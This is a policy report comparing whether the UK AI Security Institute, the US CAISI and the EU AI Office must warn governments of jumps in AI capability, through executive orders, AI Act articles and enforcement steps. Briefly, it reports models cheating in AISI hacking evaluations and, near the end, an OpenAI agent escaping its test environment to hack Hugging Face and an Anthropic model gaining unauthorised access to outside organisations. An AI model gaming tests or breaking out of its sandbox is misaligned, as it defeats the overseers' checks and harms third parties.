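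Such a finding would be hard to turn into a legal trigger. In another post on its *Blog* from mid-2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models score differently when testers let them use more computing power, which also changes how fast AI appears to be advancing. A legal threshold would therefore have to specify how much computing power testers should use. In July, AISI added that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

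No rule sets how often AISI must report, either. Its blog lists a third progress report in February 2024 and a fourth in May, but no fifth. Annual reviews followed in November 2024 and December 2025. Readers lost little from this change, but AISI could stop its other publications in the same way.

In October 2026 AISI moved closer to the work of a standards body when it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. The paper covers the challenges facing frontier AI developers and the technical practices AISI considers most urgent. AISI does not seek to mandate requirements in it, and companies remain free to ignore its advice. It plans to develop the practices with industry and others. Narayan announced the paper in his speech on the same day and said AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.

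### The six questions

1. Is there a binding text? There is none for AISI itself. The nearest binding rule is the Civil Service Code, which applies to its staff as civil servants and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when they advise ministers. The code requires their advice to be honest but doesn't list findings that they must report.

2. Does it say "must" or "may"? The 2023 paper mostly uses "will", which in a policy paper expresses an intention. AI Security Institute's *About* simply lists "informing policymakers" as part of its work.

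3. What triggers the warning? Nothing does. "Rapid and unexpected advances" might have served as a very loose trigger, but the current mission no longer includes the phrase.

4. Who receives it? No text names a minister. The Central AI Risk Function was the most specific recipient in 2023, and it belonged to a department that the Prime Minister has since broken up.

5. By when? There is no deadline, either for a single alarming result or for the next Trends Report.

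6. What must the recipient do next? Ministers don't have to do anything. The 2023 paper did call for a response to the institute's findings, but from companies, which were to take action "where governments identify potential risks".

AISI therefore has a general task of informing government but no duty to warn. Its staff don't need a special power to brief a minister, since they already work for one. But the Civil Service Code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, so AISI could not warn the public by publishing a finding that ministers wanted kept quiet.

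### Closeness to ministers

Arguably, a formal duty would add little, because AISI is already close to the people it would have to warn. Jade Leung, who became its vice-chair in September 2026, is also security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Narayan attends cabinet. In November AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, and the Prime Minister's Office published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Staff with this much access can warn ministers directly, whereas a formal duty might have them arguing over whether a result met the legal test.

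A flexible remit also suits a fast-moving field. The 2023 paper left the institute free to adjust its activities within its mission. If Parliament had fixed a list of dangers that year, it might already look dated. This is a good argument against a rigid trigger for warnings, but a weaker one against any duty to warn. The Bank of England's duty depends on whether ministers may soon have to decide on spending public money, a test that still works when banks invent new products.

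The argument from closeness also depends on the people and structures staying as they are. Since November 2023 AISI has served under three prime ministers and has had two names, two parent departments and at least three versions of its mission. The 2023 paper promised funding for the rest of the decade only if the institute could show it still needed that much public money. Ministers could let the habit of warning lapse without announcing it, much as they stopped talking about the statute.

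The institute's closeness to ministers can also make it harder to give them bad news. The AI Taskforce exists partly to promote growth through AI, so some of the officials who would receive a warning also have a growth policy to defend. This doesn't show that they have suppressed a finding. But when staff warn their colleagues in private, Parliament may never learn of it, and a minister who ignored the warning may never have to explain why.

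AISI's priorities could change for well-intentioned reasons. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build Britain's AI testing industry, and accept that this would need a political decision to widen its mandate. They note that putting less emphasis on pre-release tests would free up staff for other work. The proposal may be good for the economy, but those tests are AISI's best chance of seeing a capability jump before the public does, and no law obliges ministers to continue them.

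Kyle's 2024 plan to make AISI an arm's-length body would have made it harder for ministers to steer or silence, but its staff would probably also have seen less of ministers. If Parliament makes AISI independent without adding a duty to warn, ministers could hear less from it than they do now.

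## The remit of the US institute under successive presidential orders

Like AISI, CAISI has no statute of its own. Its remit has come from presidents and commerce secretaries. A presidential order has more legal weight than a British policy paper because it binds federal agencies, but a new president can revoke it immediately. Five presidential documents since October 2023 relate to CAISI or to the testing of frontier models. Only one came close to requiring a warning to the White House, and it is unclear whether that one still applies.

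### Executive Order 14110: companies report to Commerce

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. His administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later, so the order doesn't mention it. The order instead required NIST to produce guidelines and benchmarks for evaluating AI, particularly abilities that could cause harm in areas such as hacking and biology.

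The strictest part of the order was section 4.2. It told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the government make demands of industry, to obtain regular reports from the developers of the most powerful models. Companies had to report three things:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them
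- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done about them.

Until NIST issued its guidance, the test results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. A duty to warn would need a similar short list of dangerous abilities.

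Until Commerce chose another threshold, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company can count operations, so nobody had to judge whether a model was dangerous before the obligation began. The rule also covered planned training, so Commerce could learn of an unusually large training run months before there was a model to test. The drawback is that a more efficient developer could reach the same abilities with less computing power and never have to report.

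The order did not create a duty to warn the President. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department, but the department didn't have to pass on an alarming result. The Department of Homeland Security did have to send the President a report on AI models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only once, within 180 days.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter. The bureau had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

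### The October 2024 memorandum, clause by clause

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which is a president's written instruction to agencies on security matters. It assigned tasks to the AI Safety Institute by name, most of them in section 3.3.

The first clauses made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing, before or after release. It was to lead unclassified tests for risks in hacking, biology, chemical weapons and autonomous behaviour. The Department of Energy led on nuclear risk, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and cyber security, was to build a classified test of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. Any agency that tested an AI system had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The institute would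 therefore have seen more of the government's evidence than any other body.

The next clause is the closest any of the five documents comes to a duty to warn. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, the institute had to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such capabilities. The institute then had to share feedback on the risks it found with the National Security Adviser, other agencies and the developer.

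This clause does well on most of the six questions. It was binding and used "shall", the trigger was a risk found in testing, and the recipient was the National Security Adviser, who works directly with the President. The deadline is less certain. The feedback was to cover risks and "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment", and "prior to deployment" could describe either when the developer should act or when the institute should give its feedback. The bigger weakness is that the duty applied to a first round of tests, so a lawyer could argue that it ended when those tests did. The clause also didn't require the adviser to do anything with the feedback.

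A separate clause covered dangerous capabilities. If the institute or another agency determined that a model's capabilities could be used to significantly harm public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending safeguards. This resembles a duty to warn, but the warning goes to the developer. The clause doesn't mention the President, although a president would want to know about such a finding.

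The institute had to submit a report to the President, through the National Security Adviser, within 270 days and at least once a year after that. The report had to summarise the findings of safety assessments, whether the institute had thought safeguards necessary and whether they had worked, and how adequate the testing tools were. The last item is worth copying because tests can miss what a model is able to do, so a president needs to know how far to trust a reassuring result. But like the US financial stability council's report to Congress, this one was due on a fixed schedule, so an alarming result could have waited months.

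The first tests were due by 22 April 2025 and the first report by 21 July, both after the change of president. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the institute ever filed the report, because it would have gone to the White House privately.

It is also unclear whether the memorandum is still in force. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate document. But the order that revoked 14110 also required the National Security Adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Three days later Trump signed another order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that required advisers to review what agencies had done under 14110 and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. This review could also have covered the memorandum, because Biden had issued it to fulfil a section of 14110.

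Presidents can withdraw such memoranda without publishing the decision, so the absence of a public repeal would be weak evidence that this one is still in force. Relying on it as a current duty would be unwise. Even if it is still in force, the clause on feedback to the National Security Adviser probably no longer applies, which leaves only the annual report.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

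Trump's second AI order called for an action plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, two days after the institute's first report to the President would have been due. By then the Commerce Department had renamed the institute CAISI.

Under the plan, CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. It was also to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses, compare American models with those of rivals, and keep the government's security tests up to date. The plan's reason for this work is similar to an argument for early warning, namely that because American companies were ahead, the dangers in their models were a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have.

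The plan did not specify whom CAISI should alert when it saw such a preview. The closest provision was a proposed centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security with CAISI's help, for sharing information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. The centre could get a warning to a utility, but the plan named no event that would require CAISI to contact the White House.

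The plan wouldn't have created a duty in any case, because it is made up of "recommended policy actions" and sets no penalty or reporting rule for agencies that don't carry them out. A later White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) described it as a plan for "examining and removing onerous regulations", which suggests that the evaluation work was not its main selling point.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is the most detailed document on testing that Trump has signed, but it does not name CAISI.

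Section 3 created a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cyber security agency, share the job of building it and had 60 days, until 1 August, to do so. They must consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the White House added the Commerce Secretary's role only after a draft in May.

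The NSA's director decides which models are covered, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the director of CISA, among others. Two of these officials work in the White House, so people close to the President should learn of a very capable model before the NSA designates it. This is a useful side effect, but it isn't a duty to warn, because the order requires the NSA to consult them about whether a model meets a technical threshold. It doesn't require anyone to tell the President what the result means or what the government should prepare for. NIST is not on the list for this second consultation.

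The assessments themselves go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order has no equivalent phrase for the President or the cabinet.

The same section sets up a voluntary framework for early access. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR.

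A month is long enough to run hacking tests and brief a minister, but probably too short to repair old software across a country's hospitals. Developers choose whether to take part, so the government may get no time with the model that worries it most. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new models, so officials who saw something alarming couldn't use the section to delay a release.

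The order also contains a different kind of warning system. It required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and check software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 July 2026 as the date for the order's 30-day tasks, including this one. The clearinghouse could spread news of a dangerous flaw quickly, but it deals with flaws one at a time, and a minister might need to hear that a new model can find thousands of them.

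An existing intelligence directive, ICD 190, may partly fill the gap. It requires the NSA, as an intelligence agency, to report "critical information", meaning threats serious enough to need the President's immediate attention. An AI test result might qualify if it revealed a serious enough threat. But the directive was not written for AI benchmarks, the June order doesn't connect the two, and the directive doesn't cover CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

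In its new role, the NSA may be a better source of warnings about cyberattacks than a small civilian centre, because it has secure premises, hackers on its staff and long experience of briefing presidents. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help design a pathogen would not make a model a covered model. Classification also prevents outsiders from knowing where the threshold lies or checking whether officials acted when a model crossed it. Anyone with rainfall data can make that check for Japan's emergency weather warnings.

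### The halt to publication

CAISI and its predecessor used to publish their findings. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released joint test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By November 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

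Meanwhile, CAISI officials had begun reporting informally to the White House in response to a request, according to the PBS News version of *AP sources* (2026). This gave the White House easier access to CAISI's findings at about the time they became harder for the public to see.

The two changes are compatible because publication and warning are for different readers. A minister needs to know quickly and in detail, including details that would help an attacker. A public report has to leave those details out, and it usually takes weeks to clear. The Bank of England's notifications to the Treasury, for example, can be effective without being published. How much a centre publishes therefore does not show whether it is telling the President what he needs to act on.

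However, a safeguard is lost when CAISI stops publishing. When it published its results, Congress and outside researchers could read them and ask what the administration was doing about them, even if officials had failed to pass them on. Published results also provide a record of what models could do last year, and without that record it's harder to argue that a new result is a jump in capability. Without publication, outsiders couldn't tell whether CAISI had failed to warn anyone or the White House had ignored its warning, as in the Khashoggi case.

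Some work connected to the centre still appears under other names. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The benchmark can help others look for danger, but it doesn't reveal what CAISI has found in any particular model.

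### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. NIST updated its AI topic page the next day, and the page is now called *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name the press was using by mid-October.

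The order seems to have changed the centre's name but not its tasks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and everything else applies only as far as the law allows. None of these provisions requires anyone to test a model or warn a minister.

More than two months later, some federal agencies were still writing "AI" instead of the new term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

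The wording could still matter to anyone drafting a duty to warn. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella explains. A law requiring an institute to alert the President at the first credible sign of superintelligence would once have been hard to apply, but everyone would have understood that it referred to something extraordinary. In federal documents the word now covers any AI, including a spam filter, so the same requirement would be useless.

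The legal definition of AI may change too. The order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, which only Congress can amend. That period ended on 28 November. A narrower definition could reduce the range of systems that AI laws cover, and with it the work of any agency whose remit depends on those laws.

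### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

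Its main job is coordination. Trump said it would help ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting American interests. It is to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. This remit is very broad, and the aim of keeping America in the lead could conflict with a warning that suggested slowing a release.

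By mid-October the Force had begun work under a 120-day deadline, which should expire around February 2027, and had told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Like section 4.2 of Biden's order, the instruction covers what companies tell the government. Incident reports could alert the Force to trouble early, but they come after something has gone wrong, and a test may reveal a capability jump before it causes any incident.

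The Force is an obvious place for an institute to report something alarming, because few bodies in Washington have more direct access to the President. Clayton also holds the office that issued ICD 191, so he could issue a similar directive on AI to the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. That directive could not bind CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

### The six questions today

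As of early December 2026, no published presidential document clearly requires CAISI to warn anyone of a jump in AI capabilities. CAISI informs the White House out of habit and when officials ask.

1. Is there a binding text? The June 2026 order binds the agencies it names, but CAISI is not among them. If the 2024 memorandum is still in force, CAISI must report to the President at least once a year.

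2. Does it say "must" or "may"? The June order uses "shall" for building the tests and designing the access framework. For sharing the results it uses "as appropriate", which leaves officials to decide.

3. What triggers the warning? Nothing triggers one. The designation of a covered frontier model would make a fairly good trigger, because a named official has to make it against a threshold set in advance, but it applies only to hacking and has no warning attached.

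4. Who receives it? No text in force names a recipient for CAISI's findings, unless the memorandum survives. In practice it is likely to be Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to them, according to a story in The Information that Reuters summarised in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official explained the plan by pointing to problems of coordination with the Commerce Department.

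5. By when? There is no deadline. The 30 days in the June order limit how long the government may have a model before trusted partners get it, and officials could use all of that time without telling the President anything.

6. What must the recipient do next? Nothing. The June order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that suffered an attack after officials ignored a test result could not sue under it.

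## How the EU AI Office designates, monitors and investigates models

Unlike AISI and CAISI, the AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024. The Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report to the Office. The Office can demand access to those models, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine the developers or take a model off the market. But nearly all the reporting is from companies to the Office, which can mostly decide for itself whom to tell what it learns.

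### The founding decision

The Commission created the Office with the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, after negotiators had agreed on the Act but before it became law. The decision is binding, and it introduces the Office's tasks with the word "shall".

One of the AI Office's tasks is "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks stemming from general-purpose AI models", partly by responding to alerts from a panel of independent scientists. This is closer to a mandate to watch for danger than anything in AISI's current remit. But the clause does not require the Office to pass on any particular finding, and it specifies no recipient or deadline.

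A later article requires the Office to support other Commission departments, partly "to raise awareness about emerging risks". The audience is the Commission's own civil servants, and an annual seminar would arguably satisfy the requirement. AISI has a similar general task of informing, but no binding text requires it.

Under the decision, the Office must also help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and make the EU's economy more competitive. Officials who thought a release should be delayed would have to weigh that view against these goals. The Commission can revise the decision without a vote in the European Parliament, and according to the preamble, a revision is expected once the Act is law.

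### Classification and notification

The Act's strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The article also includes a test that is easier to apply. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations in total, unless its developer shows otherwise. That threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

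A standard estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each parameter and token, training takes about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

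This is 3.6 times the threshold. The model would cross it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data, the total would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

Article 52 gives the provider, the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market, two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". In the example, the developer knows before training begins whether the model will meet the condition, because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of training data. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, likewise notes that training takes a lot of planning and that companies allocate the computing power in advance. The Commission should therefore hear of a large model months before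 anyone can test it. A company could still delay the deadline by saying that its plans weren't final.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission must reject the argument if it isn't well supported, so the stricter rules apply in doubtful cases.

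### Designation on the Commission's own initiative

The Commission may also designate a model that no provider has notified, including one below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
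- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users.

The fifth criterion is the most useful for spotting a capability jump. None of the criteria measures how much better a model is than the one before it, although the Commission can amend the list. Designation is also discretionary, so officials who knew of a small but dangerous model and did nothing wouldn't breach this article.

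A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list doesn't have to explain officials' concerns about each model.

### Whether computing power reveals a capability jump

Like Biden's threshold, this one can miss a developer that trains its models more efficiently. If a new training method produced the same abilities with a quarter of the computation, the 400-billion-parameter model would need only 0.9 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold, though it would be just as dangerous. To address this, Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", but the version in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure.

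Developers can also make a model more capable without training it further. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks because of their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software and tools that developers build around a model. AISI found that letting a finished model use more computing power on each task can also change what it achieves. Conversely, a company can spend far more on training and get a model only slightly better than its last.

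The threshold still has the advantages of Biden's rule, since officials can apply it before a model exists and without judging how dangerous the model is. It only has to identify the companies that should do the testing and reporting, and officials can designate dangerous models that fall below it.

Providers must also notify the Office separately of each new model above the threshold. If a provider's next training run were ten times larger than its last, the Office might learn of this early enough to prepare. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition, so a provider might give no figure more precise than "more than 10^25".

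The threshold works reasonably well for deciding who has to report to the Office, but it would be a poor trigger for a duty to warn ministers because most new frontier models will exceed it.

### What providers must report

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. They must also give information to companies that build products on their models. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

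Article 55 adds four obligations for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days or hours.

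The incident rule is the closest of these obligations to a duty to warn, but it applies too late to reveal most capability jumps. A serious incident is, broadly, an event that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If a company discovered in testing that its new model could find thousands of software flaws, no serious incident would have occurred yet. The company would have to consider the result in its risk assessment, where the Office might find it, but Article 55 doesn't require the company to send an alert.

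### From a request for documents to a ban

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to use its powers. Under Article 89, the Office "may take the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply. The Office's founding decision gives it the separate task of watching for risks, and a model can create a new risk even if its provider has followed every rule.

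Outsiders can also report problems to the Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July 2026 for companies that build their own systems on someone else's model, and these companies must identify themselves. A separate tool lets people who work with AI companies report violations anonymously, which could alert the Office early to a danger that a provider had not disclosed.

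An investigation usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, and the provider must supply it by the Commission's deadline.

Next, the Office may test the model itself under Article 92, either because documents are not enough to show whether the provider complies or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk group. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. National governments may therefore learn that the Office has doubts about a model, but the consultation doesn't oblige the Office to tell them what the tests find.

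In July 2026 the Commission set out how much access it can demand in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights, source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so that it can't see what they are testing. AISI, by contrast, has to rely on companies' goodwill for access. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must check whether they have had contracts with AI companies, going back at least 12 months.

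Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office can first discuss the problem with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding. Providers have procedural rights under Article 94.

The Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the July regulation gives it at least 21 days to do so. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

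The procedure can take a long time, so the July regulation adds an emergency route. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It also needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so a company that had properly assessed and reduced the risks could release a very capable model without giving the Commission grounds to use this power.

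| Step | Who acts | Duty or power | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor unforeseen risks | AI Office | Duty | None |
| Raise awareness of emerging risks | AI Office | Duty | None |
| Notify a model that meets the threshold | Provider | Duty | Two weeks |
| Update the threshold | Commission | Duty, "when necessary" | None |
| Designate a model on its own initiative | Commission | Power | None |
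| Publish the list of models | Commission | Duty | None, but must keep it up to date |
| Report serious incidents | Provider | Duty | "Without undue delay" |
| Monitor compliance | AI Office | Power | None |
| Request documents | Commission | Power; the provider must reply | Set in the request |
| Evaluate a model | AI Office | Power, after consulting the Board | None |
| Request mitigation or withdrawal | Commission | Power | None |
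| Impose a fine | Commission | Power | Five years from the conduct, with extensions |

The precise duties in the table fall on companies. The Office's own duties are worded so loosely that a breach would be hard to show. None requires the Office to tell a commissioner or a national minister that a model has become dangerous.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until a year later. During that year, the Office held technical discussions with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission called these discussions its "first tool of choice" and said it would continue them, using its new powers where the discussions weren't enough. It also said that most of the relevant providers had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice,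 a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU. He reports that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests were a preliminary step that might lead to formal investigations, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

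By October the Office was scrutinising OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the EU's inquiry. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

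The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. So in these two cases it has used only the mildest of its formal powers. It doesn't appear to have fined any provider under these rules or compelled one to hand over a model for testing.

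This pace may be sensible for an investigation that could end in a large fine, but it is too slow for a warning. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so formal proceedings would begin about five months after it became public. The inquiry could still help the Office better understand what to look for in other companies' models.

The Office's small staff may limit how much it can do. Asked about the EU's technical capacity, Virkkunen said that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI, which has no rules to enforce, has more than twice that many technical staff. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Office can also hire outside experts.

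The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's online edition, which highlights changed passages, shows no changes in the articles on classification, notification, document requests, evaluations, corrective measures and fines. According to its preamble, the amending regulation aims in part to ease the burden on companies that are outgrowing the legal definition of a small business.

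The changes may have given the Office more work. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the Office alone should supervise certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Commission's complaints page now refers to systems within the Office's "exclusive competence", which suggests that some version of the proposal was adopted. Supervising more products could take staff away from monitoring new models, though it might also show them how people use those models.

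### Models used only inside a company

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market. It excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

The exclusion doesn't cover every unreleased model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a company can count as having placed a model on the market if it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that ran its European customer support on an unreleased model would probably fall under the Act.

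Recital 97 suggests that the rules should not normally apply to purely internal use, but that models with systemic risk "should always be subject" to their obligations. That seems to bring the most powerful internal models under the Act. However, the same recital repeats the exception for research and development. Recitals also can't create obligations by themselves, though they can help courts interpret a law.

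The uncertainty matters most when a company uses an unreleased model to develop a more powerful one. The UK science department suggested watching for this use as an early sign of danger, and it is the use a company could most easily describe as research.

The Office has a stronger claim to oversee a model that a company intends to sell. The provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows the model will cross the threshold, and Article 55 covers risks from a model's "development" as well as its use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the summer's hacks could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts questioned this reading in October because both breaches happened during testing.

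OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission's questions, so the research exemption hasn't stopped the Commission from getting at least some information about the breaches. Both companies sell models in Europe, which gives them good reason to cooperate. A developer that kept its best model entirely for its own researchers would have less to lose by refusing and, unless EU courts rule otherwise, a plausible legal argument for doing so.

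## The EU scientific panel's power to raise an alert

The AI Office can mostly decide whom to tell about a dangerous model. The AI Act also lets a panel of outside scientists warn the Office by issuing a "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned statement that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk. No law gives AISI or CAISI a comparable procedure.

### The 60 experts

*Article 68*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to set up the panel and lists alerting the AI Office as the panel's first task. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The rules for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, so nobody could issue a qualified alert for ten months.

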